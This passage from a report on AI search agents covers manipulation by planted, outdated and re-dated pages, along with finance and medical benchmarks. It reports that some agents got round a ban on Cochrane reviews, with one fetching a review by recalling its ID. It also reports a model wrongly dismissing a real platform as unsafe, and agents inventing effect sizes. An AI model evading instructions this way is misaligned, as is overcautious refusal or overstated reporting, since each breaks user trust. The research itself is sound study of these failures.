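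These figures describe questions that the network had targeted, and the share for ordinary questions is presumably much lower. They also do not prove that the articles got clients more mentions. The assistants named the network's clients in 52% of answers and the leading brand in the category in 68%, and clients that published more articles were not mentioned more often. Assistants also reported unfavourable facts. When the researchers asked whether one stock-advisory firm was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned that a regulator had penalised it.

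An answer based on a planted article can match its source word for word, so a reader who clicks the link and finds the claim there learns that the assistant copied it correctly, but not whether it is true.

### Pages that used to be right

Old information can do as much damage as false information. In September 2008 a 2002 article about the bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company, accurate when it was written, resurfaced on the website of a Florida newspaper. The page did not show the original date, Google's news service listed the article as new, and a summary reached investors through Bloomberg. The share price fell by as much as 76% within minutes, before Nasdaq halted trading. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (2009), by Carlos Carvalho, Nicholas Klagge and Emanuel Moench, found that the shares closed 11.2% down even though the mistake was public by then, and took about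 a week to recover fully.

Financial figures often become outdated because companies restate past results to correct errors and adjust them to keep periods comparable. In May 2024 NVIDIA reported earnings of $5.98 per share for the first quarter of its fiscal 2025. It split each share into ten the following month, and its later releases give $0.60 for the same quarter. Both figures come from the primary source, but an agent that compares the old one with a recent quarter will wrongly report a collapse in earnings. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics also revises each month's employment figure twice over the next two months and again in a yearly update, while news stories about the first figure stay online.

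Tests of agents on outdated facts have used general questions, not restated financial accounts. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses 144 questions whose answers change over days or weeks. With live search, the best model, GPT-5.4, answered 70.1% correctly. The two strongest models failed more often after finding the right page than because they missed it. When they failed after finding it, the usual reason was that other pages contradicted it.

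To find out which pages cause the harm, the researchers turned off live search and gave three models the right page along with a fixed set of misleading ones.

| Pages given with the right one | GPT-5.4-mini (%) | Qwen3.8-27B (%) | GLM-4.7-Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 70.1 | 64.2 |
| Outdated pages | 64.6 | 63.9 | 56.8 |
| Outdated pages and pages on a slightly different question | 55.6 | 61.8 | 51.4 |
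| The same, plus old pages with new dates and invented claims | 43.1 | 43.1 | 34.8 |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0 | 34.7 | 28.6 |

Pages that were only out of date lowered each model's score by six or seven points. Models seem to handle them by relying on the page with the latest date, and accuracy fell by 7.3 points when the researchers swapped the dates of the correct and outdated pages. This method fails when an old page carries a new date, as the United article did. Hu and colleagues always combined such pages with invented claims, so the table doesn't show how much a false date alone lowers accuracy.

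In science, the clearest case of outdated material is a retracted paper, which a journal has withdrawn because its findings are unreliable. Copies usually stay online, and other papers go on citing them. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles. The models wrongly answered that 82% to 88% of the articles had not been retracted. When they did identify a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason. They rarely made the opposite error, with 28 false claims of retraction among 34,070 sound articles.

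These models had no web access, so the result shows only that an agent cannot rely on memory to spot a retraction. An agent with search could look up the article's status, but Thelwall did not test whether it would do so without being asked.

### Which defences help

The simplest defence is to instruct the agent to verify what it finds. The prompt in the invented web already included such an instruction, and GPT-5 still fell to 18.2%. In DRNoise, a general instruction to check the evidence raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28 correct answers out of 100. More specific instructions to check summaries against the underlying records raised it to 67 and 64. But those instructions point to the kind of false page used in the test, and a user rarely knows in advance what kind to expect.

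Zhu and colleagues told one of their research agents to treat retrieved information as unverified until it found primary or independent support. The share of reports that adopted the false conclusion fell from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%. When a second agent instead checked each claim in the finished report, the share fell to 20–58%. Using both measures worked best for two of the models but worse than either measure alone for the third. The checking agent searched the same contaminated results, so it could find the false document again and take it as confirmation.

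Corroboration also helps only if the sources are independent. Chen and colleagues showed that false sources become more persuasive as more of them agree. Tang and colleagues found that the network they mapped copied its articles from platform to platform, often within an hour. An agent that accepts any claim with two sources would accept many of the claims in these articles. Tang and colleagues recommend that assistants treat pages from a coordinated group as a single source. When the question is about a company's revenue, the agent can avoid the problem by using the company's filing.

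Comparing dates did not help in the experiment by Hu and colleagues. They tried ranking pages by relevance and date, and also had the models list each page's claim, date and source before answering. When the misleading pages were outdated, both methods scored slightly below answering directly. Having a model judge each page's relevance and reliability before answering worked better against invented and re-dated pages. It raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 43.1% to 57.6% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 43.1% to 59.0%, but GLM-4.7-Flash's fell from 34.8% to 19.8%, so the method depends on a model that judges pages well.

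None of these experiments restricted the search to approved sites, but some of their results suggest that doing so would help against false pages. In Hu and colleagues' test, the models scored six to nine points lower when web addresses were hidden, so they do use the source to judge a page. Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 54% of reports when the document was attributed to a prestigious institution and in 8% when it was attributed to an obscure one. A list of approved sites would help less against paid articles on established portals, such as the supplement advertisement on Sina Finance, and would not help with superseded figures in genuine filings.

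A model that resists manipulation can also reject things that are real. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model that resisted every manipulation in the main test by Chen and colleagues. But when they asked it about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI agent platform, without manipulating the search results, it dismissed the platform or its add-ons as fabricated or unsafe in 8 of 10 cases. GPT-5.4-mini gave useful answers to all ten questions, but once the researchers added fabricated pages, it recommended a nonexistent add-on every time.

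## How accurately agents answer finance questions from the web

An agent can get a finance question wrong even when every page it reads is accurate. Company accounts contain many correct numbers that answer slightly different questions, and the agent may copy one of those.

### What has to match

A financial figure is right only if it matches the question's entity, period, unit, currency, accounting definition and document version. The question writers for *FinSearchComp* (Hu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a test of financial search from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, were given a guide to avoiding ambiguity. Its examples show how much an ordinary question leaves unspecified.

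The entity is the company, or part of a company, that the question is about. Consolidated accounts include a parent company's subsidiaries, and the revenue of one region or division has the same format as the revenue of the whole company.

A company's fiscal year can differ from the calendar year, so the question "What was NVIDIA's revenue in 2024?" has two answers. A question about assets needs a date, because assets are measured at a point in time rather than over a period like revenue.

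Companies report in thousands, millions or billions, so an agent that combines figures in different units has to convert one of them. Naming the currency may not be enough to determine the exchange rate, because China's yuan has different rates onshore and offshore.

Errors that come from accounting definitions are the hardest to notice. Net income under US generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP) can differ widely from "non-GAAP" income, which companies calculate by leaving out certain costs. For a company listed in both Hong Kong and Shanghai, the market value depends on whether one values all the shares at one price or each exchange's shares at their own price. Hu, Jiao and colleagues avoided some measures because financial databases calculate them differently.

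The version matters because two official documents can give different figures for the same quarter, as NVIDIA's did before and after its share split.

*BigFinanceBench* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 928 questions written by experts. Wang and colleagues argue that an answer is useful for a decision only if another analyst can audit its source, period, accounting definition, assumptions and calculation. Most finance tests score only the final answer.

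### FinFIRST

*FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) scored the supporting evidence as well as the answer. The researchers work mainly at Inclusion AI, the AI laboratory of the Chinese company Ant Group, and bankers at China International Capital Corporation helped them build the test. More than 50 finance experts wrote the questions. A second expert solved each one from scratch, and the team kept only about one in ten candidate questions.

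The final set has 123 questions, about 60% of them in Chinese and the rest in English. Companies are the most common subject. Most questions (62%) need an explicit calculation, and about a third draw on several sources. For each question, the experts recorded the answer, the exact place in each source, the definitions, the acceptable alternatives and the tolerance for rounding. For questions whose answers change over time, they also recorded the cut-off date and the version of the evidence.

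They then broke the questions into 701 atomic criteria and divided 100 points among the criteria for each question. Raw-information criteria carry 59.5% of the points and require the right facts with the right entity, period, unit and definition. Source criteria carry 17.0% and require authoritative, current documents. Computation and answer criteria carry the remaining 23.5% and cover the calculation and the final statement.

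One question asks for Meta's 2025 advertising revenue in the United States and Canada as a percentage of all US social media advertising revenue that year, to two decimal places. The first figure comes from Meta's own disclosures, in four quarterly parts, and the second from an annual report by the trade body IAB and the accounting firm PwC. In billions of dollars:

18.259 + 20.045 + 21.331 + 25.643 = 85.278

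85.278 ÷ 117.70 = 72.45%

Each mistake below starts from real figures.

| Mistake | What fails to match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 72.45% |
| Uses Meta's worldwide advertising revenue | Entity | Over 100% |
| Leaves out the fourth quarter | Period | 50.67% |
| Uses the fourth quarter alone | Period | 21.79% |
| Multiplies the fourth quarter by four | Period | 87.15% |
| Counts the third quarter twice and omits the fourth | Period | 68.79% |
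| Divides billions by millions | Unit | 0.07% |
| Uses all US internet advertising as the total | Definition | Far below 72% |
| Uses another version of the report, with a total 1% higher | Version | 71.74% |
| Rounds each quarter to one decimal place before adding | Precision | 72.39% |

A currency error is unlikely here because both sources report in US dollars. A reader would notice a result of 0.07% or one above 100%, but 68.79% or 71.74% looks as reasonable as the right answer, so a reader would need to see the inputs to find the error.

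In this question, Meta's figure includes Canada but the industry total does not, so 72.45% overstates Meta's share of the US market. The criteria award no points for noticing this.

Naming the two sources earns 20 points, extracting the figures earns 50, and the sum, the division and the final statement earn 10 each. An answer of only "72.45%" would score 10 out of 100. An agent that quoted every input correctly but rounded too early would score 70.

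### How FinFIRST turns criteria into scores

A judge model decides whether the answer fully meets each criterion. If z is 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and 0 for one that it does not, the main scores are:

- Atomic score = sum of z over all criteria ÷ 701
- Weighted score = sum of (points × z) over all criteria ÷ 12,300
- Strict pass rate = number of questions on which every z is 1 ÷ 123

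The atomic score gives credit for partial work, but the strict pass rate is closer to what an analyst needs, since one wrong input usually spoils the result.

The unsupported-correct rate measures how often a correct answer lacks complete evidence. The researchers split each question's criteria into answer criteria and evidence criteria. In the Meta example, the sum, the division and the final statement are answer criteria, and the two sources and the extracted figures are evidence criteria. An answer is correct if it meets all the answer criteria, and fully traceable if it also meets all the evidence criteria.

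- Unsupported-correct rate = correct answers with incomplete evidence ÷ all correct answers

All 15 models had the same three tools, for web search, reading pages and running Python code, so this is a web-only test.

| Model | Atomic score (%) | Strict pass (%) | Raw information (%) | Sources (%) | Computation and answer (%) | Unsupported-correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.45 | 71.54 | 86.85 | 88.68 | 81.58 | 8.70 |
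| Claude Opus 5 | 87.59 | 69.11 | 88.98 | 89.59 | 82.72 | 9.89 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 82.31 | 61.79 | 84.29 | 83.36 | 71.93 | 13.10 |
| GLM-5.3 | 79.32 | 60.98 | 83.11 | 78.56 | 75.77 | 16.67 |
| Kimi K3 | 84.45 | 59.35 | 84.84 | 70.70 | 77.98 | 21.35 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 79.60 | 56.91 | 79.50 | 80.77 | 66.44 | 11.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.03 | 55.28 | 81.49 | 76.83 | 66.92 | 20.73 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 78.17 | 54.47 | 80.33 | 77.75 | 69.72 | 21.25 |
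| Ling-3.0-Flash-Fin | 75.89 | 52.85 | 78.43 | 82.45 | 61.25 | 10.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.03 | 51.22 | 80.09 | 73.57 | 64.88 | 18.06 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.90 | 48.78 | 77.49 | 71.65 | 55.69 | 17.14 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.89 | 44.72 | 81.19 | 66.62 | 72.80 | 34.62 |
| GLM-5.2 | 70.61 | 43.09 | 69.75 | 68.30 | 54.37 | 21.54 |
| Hunyuan 3 Thinking | 65.76 | 40.65 | 70.43 | 68.01 | 50.02 | 20.34 |
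| MiniMax M3 | 63.05 | 37.40 | 65.51 | 62.97 | 46.87 | 21.05 |

Claude Opus 5 met 87.59% of the criteria but completed only 85 of the 123 questions without a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 88, the most of any model. Across the 15 models, the average strict pass rate was only 60.55% even on easy questions, most of which were short lookups. It fell to 52.90% on medium questions and 47.71% on hard ones. It was 58.54% on questions that needed one source and 46.94% on those that needed several.

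Every model scored lower on computation than on raw information, which Wang, Xiang and colleagues call a common bottleneck. Much of the gap may arise because the computation criteria depend on the raw-information criteria. An agent that misses one of Meta's quarterly figures fails one raw-information criterion and then all three computation criteria, even if its arithmetic is perfect. The computation score therefore includes some search errors a second time, so it is weak evidence that the models calculate badly, especially since they could run Python.

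Across all models, 201 of the 1,150 correct answers (17.48%) lacked complete evidence. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Ling-3.0-Flash-Fin have the same atomic score, but Gemini's correct answers were more than three times as likely as Ling's to lack complete evidence.

The judge saw only the final answer, so an "unsupported" answer may be a guess, or the agent may have opened the right filing and not named it. The judge checked each answer's figures and sources against the experts' list but did not open the cited pages. A "fully traceable" answer therefore names the right document and inputs, but nobody confirmed that its link leads to them.

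### How far to trust the ranking

GPT-5.6 Sol leads Claude Opus 5 by three questions on strict pass, but each model ran only once, so a second run could reverse that lead. GPT-5.6 Sol also returned no valid result on six questions, against one for Claude, and these counted as failures. Without the missing results, GPT-5.6 Sol's weighted score rises from 85.92% to 90.3% and Claude's from 87.61% to 88.3%, so Claude leads on partial credit only if missing results count as failures. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 62 tool calls per question and Claude 24.

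The judge was GLM-5.1, made by Z.ai, which also made three of the models tested. Eight finance experts checked 50 of its evaluations, and their agreement with it was strong (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). That sample is too small to rule out a slight bias toward particular models.

Inclusion AI built Ling-3.0-Flash-Fin, which ranked ninth on strict pass but fourth on sources and third on the unsupported-correct rate. A group that develops a finance model and a finance test together may build the same idea of good sourcing into both. The researchers also ran Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on draft questions to find ambiguities, so the final wording may be clearer to those three models than to the others.

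The models' home markets mattered too. On questions about US markets, the three American models averaged a strict pass rate of 67.47%, while the twelve Chinese models averaged 54.06%. On Hong Kong questions, the two groups scored almost the same.

### The state of play in 2025

A year earlier, Hu, Jiao and colleagues had compared agents with people. Their 635 questions are of three types. Live-data questions ask for a current figure, such as IBM's latest closing price. Simple lookups ask for one past figure, such as Starbucks' total assets on 27 September 2020 ($29,374.5 million). Complex investigations require searching a long data series, for example to find the month between January 2010 and April 2025 in which the S&P 500 share index rose most (April 2020, by 12.68%). The researchers estimate that an analyst needs one or two minutes for a live-data question, five to ten for a lookup and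 15 to 60 for an investigation.

Seventy finance professionals wrote and checked the questions, 337 on global markets and 298 on Greater China. Between 1 and 20 August 2025, the researchers tested twelve consumer web products and nine models accessed through developer interfaces. The human baseline is the average score of fifty other finance experts, who answered the questions with search tools. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for those experts and for six of the web products.

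| | Global: live data | Global: lookup | Global: complex | Greater China: live data | Greater China: lookup | Greater China: complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 100.0 | 73.3 | 51.4 | 100.0 | 88.1 | 76.7 |
| Grok 4 | 87.3 | 68.1 | 51.2 | 64.9 | 67.0 | 23.9 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 76.9 | 67.2 | 47.6 | 60.4 | 63.0 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0 | 44.5 | 27.4 | 51.9 | 46.0 | 12.5 |
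| Doubao | 61.2 | 33.6 | 22.6 | 88.3 | 63.0 | 11.4 |
| YuanBao with DeepSeek-R1 | 53.7 | 22.7 | 13.1 | 84.7 | 58.0 | 14.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (own website) | 17.9 | 19.3 | 14.3 | 56.8 | 51.0 | 13.6 |

On questions about global markets, Grok 4 averaged 68.9% and the experts 75.0%, though the two scored nearly the same on the complex questions. On questions about Greater China, the experts averaged 88.3%. The best system, ByteDance's own Doubao, reached 54.2%, followed by YuanBao with DeepSeek-R1 at 52.5%.

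Across four models tested with and without search, search raised accuracy by an average of 40.8 points on questions about live data, 29.0 on lookups and 8.1 on complex investigations.

Hu, Jiao and colleagues also estimated the effect of a financial plugin, a tool that fetches prices and company accounts directly. They compared the DeepSeek-R1 model on YuanBao, an assistant from the Chinese company Tencent that has such a plugin, with the same model on DeepSeek's own website. Averaged over the two markets, accuracy on live data was 69.2% on YuanBao and 37.3% on DeepSeek's site. YuanBao was about five points more accurate on lookups (40.3% against 35.2%), and the two were equally accurate on complex investigations. The products probably differ in other ways too, including their search systems, so the plugin may not explain all of the gain on live data.

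Several errors were failures to meet the requirements for a correct figure. Systems mistook the opening price for the closing price, mixed currencies or units, and read the wrong reporting period. On lookups, most systems took figures from news articles instead of filings, so they missed items that journalists rarely report, such as prepaid expenses. Some had a financial plugin but used ordinary web search instead.

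For live data, the researchers told the judge model to check the numbers in each answer and ignore the dates, so an answer with the right price and the wrong date counted as correct even though it might mislead a reader. The judge agreed with human graders about 95% of the time.

### Finance Agent

The American company Vals AI has updated its finance test several times as models have improved. On the first version, in 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 48.3% at an average cost of $3.69 per answer, according to the technology site The Decoder. *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026) has 537 questions about the filings of US public companies, and by May 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 led on it with 64.37%.

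One question in Vals AI's benchmark asks how the number of shares Netflix bought back changed between the fourth quarters of 2023 and 2024. The agent has to find two annual reports, add up three monthly figures in each (totals of 5,477,608 and 1,165,827 shares) and calculate a fall of 79%. For version 1.1, Vals AI replaced relative dates, such as "current year", with fixed dates in many questions.

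Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) has 927 harder questions at the level of a second- or third-year investment banking analyst. The published scores use only 450 of these, which Vals AI keeps private. Another 450 are available for a fee, and 27 are public. The fee gives Vals AI a commercial interest in the test. Agents can search the web and EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) database of filings. They also have tools for reading pages, querying the text they have fetched, calculating and looking up past share prices, so the test covers more than web search.

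Each question has a list of weighted checks. Some are "dealbreakers", key facts or numbers that a satisfactory answer must contain, and an answer that misses any of them scores zero. Other answers earn partial credit for the checks they meet. Vals AI also reports an all-pass score, the percentage of answers that meet every check. Three judge models grade each answer, and every agent runs three times.

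In June 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best partial-credit score, 57.86%. By the end of August the best score was 60.60%, according to AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026), a vendor's guide for buyers. All-pass scores were consistently 11 to 13 points lower than partial-credit scores, and in June no model scored above about 46% on all-pass.

Scores varied widely by task. In June, the top scores were above 70% on earnings analysis and general questions about filings, but no higher than 23% on financial modelling and valuing past company takeovers. Financial modelling means building a multi-step estimate, such as a company's value based on its expected cash flows.

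Vals AI publishes one graded answer that shows how hard it is to write a question with a single right answer. The agent was asked whether the health insurer Centene had to pay rebates to policyholders in 2020 or 2025. US insurers owe rebates when they spend too small a share of premiums on medical care. The agent replied that Centene owed none as a whole company but that some of its local plans did in both years, and it cited $87.5 million that a subsidiary had paid to customers in Missouri. The answer scored 60% because the grading checks required a statement that the company owed no rebate in either year. The checks treat Centene as one company, while the agent pointed out that the rebate rules apply to individual plans and states.

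Vals AI has since replaced version 2 with version 2.1, which feeds into its *Vals Index* (2026), a combined ranking across finance, coding, law and tax. On 25 November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest on version 2.1 among the 15 top-ranked models, at 69.5%, followed by Gemini 4 Neon at 68.6%. This assumes that the index lists its two finance tests in the same order as its formula does. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 60.7%. Because the test changed, the rise from 60.60% in August to 69.5% doesn't show exactly how much agents improved.

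### Why the three scores are not comparable

GPT-5.6 Sol passed 71.54% of FinFIRST's questions, Grok 4 correctly answered 68.9% of FinSearchComp's global questions, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.5% on Finance Agent v2.1. These leading results are similar only by coincidence, because each test would grade the same answer differently.

Suppose an agent answers the Meta question with 72.39% because it rounded too early, but names both sources and every input. FinSearchComp marks answers right or wrong within a tolerance set for each question, so this answer would be right if the tolerance were a tenth of a percentage point, as in its S&P 500 question. On FinFIRST, it would earn 70 points and fail the strict pass. On Finance Agent, it would score zero if the percentage were a dealbreaker and fell outside the permitted rounding. An answer of only "72.45%" would be right on FinSearchComp and earn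 10 points on FinFIRST.

The three tests also differ in their tools, questions and dates. FinFIRST gave every model the same web tools, Finance Agent adds direct search of US filings, and FinSearchComp tested finished products, which used their companies' own search systems and sometimes a financial plugin. Most of FinFIRST's questions are in Chinese, while Finance Agent's are about companies that file with the SEC. FinSearchComp's results are about a year older than the other two sets.

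Rankings on one test do not carry over to another. Gemini 3.5 Flash led Finance Agent v2 in June, while the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash came twelfth of 15 on FinFIRST's strict pass. It was weakest on sources, which Finance Agent does not score separately.

In all three tests, accuracy falls as questions need more sources and steps. It is harder to tell how far agents fall short of professionals, because only FinSearchComp also tested people on the same questions. Its experts, using search tools, got nearly half of the complex global questions wrong, so a score well below 100% on the other two tests may be closer to professional performance than it looks.

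## How well agents draw scientific conclusions from the web

A single document can show what a company earned in a quarter, but rarely whether a treatment works. An agent asked whether semaglutide protects the hearts of people with diabetes can quote every trial correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. It has to find the relevant trials, including disappointing ones that few websites mention, and judge how far to trust each one, since small or badly run trials can mislead. Where trials disagree, it has to work out why and decide how much weight to give each. It also has to state how certain the combined evidence is, because "reduces" and "may slightly reduce" can lead a doctor to different decisions.

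### What a Cochrane review does

Medical researchers do this work in systematic reviews, which search for all the relevant studies by a stated method and assess them together. Cochrane, an international organisation, publishes the best-known collection. Each review answers one question using between a few and several hundred publications, and can take more than two years to write. Cochrane aims to check the literature again about every two years, though most updates leave the conclusion unchanged.

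*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an October 2025 review of whether cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, a talking treatment, helps people with cancer. The reviewers searched five databases and several trial registries, with no restriction on language or date. They included only randomised trials and found 21, with 2,431 participants in total. They rated each trial's risk of bias and the certainty of the evidence.

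People who had the therapy scored 5.86 points lower on a 28-point scale of insomnia severity than people who received no active treatment. A lookup would return that number, but the reviewers concluded that the therapy "may slightly reduce" the score. "May" reflects the certainty of the evidence, which was mostly low or very low, and "slightly" reflects the size of the effect compared with the smallest difference that matters to patients.

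### How SciConBench scores a conclusion

Jung and colleagues at Princeton University and three other institutions built a benchmark, SciConBench, from these reviews. A language model rewrote each review's objectives as a question, and the review's conclusions serve as the reference answer. The benchmark had 9,214 questions in October 2026 and grows every month as Cochrane publishes new reviews. Medical students checked 100 questions and judged 92 faithful to the review.

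The agent answers with a conclusion of no more than a paragraph. Language models split this paragraph and the reference answer into atomic facts, which a judge model, GPT-5.4-mini, then labels. The judge decides whether the review supports, contradicts or does not support each of the agent's facts. It also checks which of the reference facts the agent's paragraph covers. The labels produce three scores between 0 and 1:

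- Factual precision = (supported facts ÷ all the agent's facts) × (1 − contradicted facts ÷ all the agent's facts)
- Factual recall = reference facts the agent covered ÷ all reference facts
- Factual F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose an agent states 10 facts, of which the review supports six, contradicts two and does not mention two. Precision is the share supported times the share not contradicted, or 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If the agent covers half of the reference facts, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.49. A contradicted fact lowers precision more than an unmentioned one. If the review had not mentioned the two contradicted facts, precision would have been 0.60.

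F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, so an agent gains little from writing one safe sentence or listing everything it found. The researchers calculate F1 for each conclusion and then average the results, so the published F1 scores cannot be calculated from the average precision and recall.

### Blocking the published answer

Cochrane's conclusions are on the open web, so an agent can answer a question by finding the review. Jung reports in *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* that agents did this even though they were instructed not to use Cochrane reviews. DeepSeek V4 Pro recalled a review's identification number and used it to fetch the article from Europe PMC, a database of biomedical papers, until the researchers closed the loophole.

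To limit the chance that a model remembered the answers from training, the researchers tested the first eight systems only on the 268 reviews published after every model's training data ended. To limit the chance that an agent found the answers online, they built a "clean room", software that filters everything the agent gets when it searches Google, searches research papers or reads web pages. The filter removes Cochrane's own sites, search results with "Cochrane" or the review's title in their titles, and anything published after the review. It also blocks any page whose text contains "Cochrane" or the review's title.

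The rule on page text is crude because many sound papers mention Cochrane, for example when they use its method for rating bias. When the researchers checked 150 tool outputs by hand, about 93% of what the filter blocked was a real leak, and the filter caught about 97% of the leaks. It blocked every copy of the target reviews and missed only indirect leaks, such as news coverage. Older versions of a review can also get past the filter under a different title. Perplexity's two agents use their own search system, so the researchers had to rely on its filters, which can exclude at most 20 addresses.

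For the five systems that used Google search regularly, the filter acted on 50% to 82% of their searches. Cochrane reviews naturally appear in searches on medical questions, so these figures show how often the answer was available, but not how often an agent was looking for it.

### Results with and without the clean room

The table gives F1 scores, and the last column uses unrounded scores. Sonar Deep Research answered only 100 of the 268 questions because of its cost.

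| System | No web access | Open web | Clean room | Loss in the clean room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-deep-research | – | 0.508 | 0.337 | 0.170 |
| OpenAI o4-mini-deep-research | – | 0.427 | 0.315 | 0.113 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 | 0.085 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | – | 0.351 | 0.237 | 0.115 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | – | 0.392 | 0.220 | 0.172 |
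| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 | 0.020 |
| DR Tulu | – | 0.175 | 0.145 | 0.030 |

The best clean-room score was 0.337, and every system scored 0.020 to 0.172 lower with the filter on. Jung and colleagues conclude that much of the systems' apparent skill on the open web came from retrieving the published answer.

In the clean room, where a filter kept the answer out of reach, web search did not measurably improve any of the three models' scores over answering from memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored almost the same both ways, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro scored lower with search. Only Gemini's drop is clear, because the study can reliably detect only differences of about 0.037 or more. Search may have failed to help partly because the models already remembered relevant evidence. The reviews were new, but many of the trials they assess, and some earlier versions of the reviews, were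 probably in the models' training data. The filter also removed some legitimate evidence.

A person with a medical question would want the agent to find the Cochrane review, so the clean-room score applies mainly to questions that nobody has reviewed yet. The open-web score does not quite reflect ordinary use either, because the researchers also told agents in that condition not to use Cochrane reviews, and agents that obeyed went without the best source.

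### Google's AI answers and OpenEvidence

The researchers also audited three public products in conditions closer to ordinary use. Google AI Overview is the summary that appears above search results, AI Mode is Google's conversational search, and OpenEvidence is a service for doctors. The researchers gave all three the same 268 questions, with no filter and no ban on Cochrane reviews, and asked for the highest-quality and most up-to-date evidence.

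| Product | Precision | Recall | F1 | Conclusions with at least one contradiction (%) | Facts that contradict the review (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 0.580 | 0.541 | 0.522 | 50.8 | 3.0 |
| Google AI Overview | 0.508 | 0.367 | 0.384 | 56.3 | 5.5 |
| Google AI Mode | 0.443 | 0.380 | 0.361 | 59.0 | 6.2 |

OpenEvidence did best, but its conclusions covered only about half of the reference facts. Jung and colleagues attribute the failures to poor synthesis, because the review was available online. But the audit did not record whether each product had found the review, so some products may have failed because they didn't find it.

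The contradiction rates are high partly because a single contradicted fact is enough to count a whole conclusion. OpenEvidence's conclusions contained nearly 30 facts on average. If the judge wrongly marked just 1% of facts as contradictions, about a quarter of conclusions of that length would contain at least one such error. The definition of a contradiction is also broad. The guidelines for the doctors who checked the judge include claims that overstate the review's finding as well as claims that reverse it. OpenEvidence's 50.8% rate therefore does not mean that half of its answers were wrong about whether the treatment works.

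The same caution applies to the eight systems in the main test, where between 44.8% and 84.0% of conclusions contained a contradiction. GPT-5.1 on the open web had the highest rate, but it also wrote the longest conclusions, with about 54 facts each, and only 4.3% of those facts contradicted the review.

### Where the conclusions go wrong

The researchers read 20 randomly chosen logs to see where the errors arose. They found synthesis errors in 18 and search or source selection errors in six. In the BBC news test by Suzgun and colleagues, failed retrieval was the most common cause of error. Twenty logs are too few for precise rates, but the difference is plausible because a single page usually answers a news question.

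The agents often claimed that a treatment works when the evidence was "insufficient" or "very uncertain", sometimes after retrieving the Cochrane review itself. They also reported precise effect sizes that were not in any page they had retrieved. A reader could catch an invented figure by checking the cited source, but would have to read the studies to notice that a conclusion is too confident.

The researchers also examined 30 conclusions for common types of error. In one, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that "high-quality evidence" showed the DASH diet, which doctors recommend for high blood pressure, reduces cardiovascular disease. The Cochrane review called the effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive and rated the certainty of the evidence low to very low.

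Another example is less clear-cut. On bleeding in the brain, o3-deep-research wrote that large trials had found no statistically significant benefit from early open surgery. The researchers class this as an error about the direction of the effect, because the review concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve recovery and reduce deaths. But the agent described one type of operation and the review's conclusion covers clot removal in general, so both could be true. The agent may have erred by answering a narrower question than the one it received.

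DR Tulu, an open-source research agent, had the lowest score and relied mostly on search extracts. About 93% of its tool calls were searches of research papers that returned short passages, and only 0.4% opened a page. It is a much smaller model than the others, which may also explain part of its low score. Its developers had reported results comparable to OpenAI's deep research system on other benchmarks.

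Most systems' performance varied little between areas of medicine. Reviews of treatments, which made up 238 of the 268 reviews, were harder than the others for every system except DR Tulu. Treatment reviews usually require the agent to combine numerical results from several trials.

### How far to trust the scores

Precision penalizes a true statement that is missing from the review as much as an invented one. An agent loses points for mentioning a side effect that the reviewers did not study or, on the open web, a trial that came out after the reviewers' search. Depending on the system and the condition, 35% to 70% of the agents' facts were unsupported by the review, while only 3% to 8% contradicted it. The published labels do not show how many of the unsupported facts were true.

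The judge was also given only the review's abstract and plain-language summary, so it could mark a fact from the body of the review as unsupported. This affects longer answers more, since they have more room for such facts. GPT-5.1's clean-room conclusions contained about 53 facts each, compared with about 10 or 11 in the reference conclusions.

Recall avoids this problem because it measures only whether the agent covered what the reviewers considered important. It is the stronger evidence that agents fall short. In the main test, GPT-5.1 had the highest average recall in the clean room, at 0.408, so even the most thorough agent missed more than half of the reference facts on average.

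Two doctors often disagreed about the labels. They gave the same precision label to 69% of 129 facts (Cohen's kappa 0.519, moderate agreement) and the same recall label to 83% of 119 facts (kappa 0.658). A third doctor settled the disagreements. GPT-5.4-mini agreed with each of the two doctors about as often as they agreed with each other, and it matched the final labels on 83% of the facts for precision and 90% for recall.

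Some of the judge's errors came from being too strict. One agent wrote that antibiotics do not meaningfully shorten upper respiratory or sinus infections in children. Both doctors accepted this, but the judge rejected it because the review used different terms for the illness and the outcome. Such errors lower the scores of agents that paraphrase medical terms.

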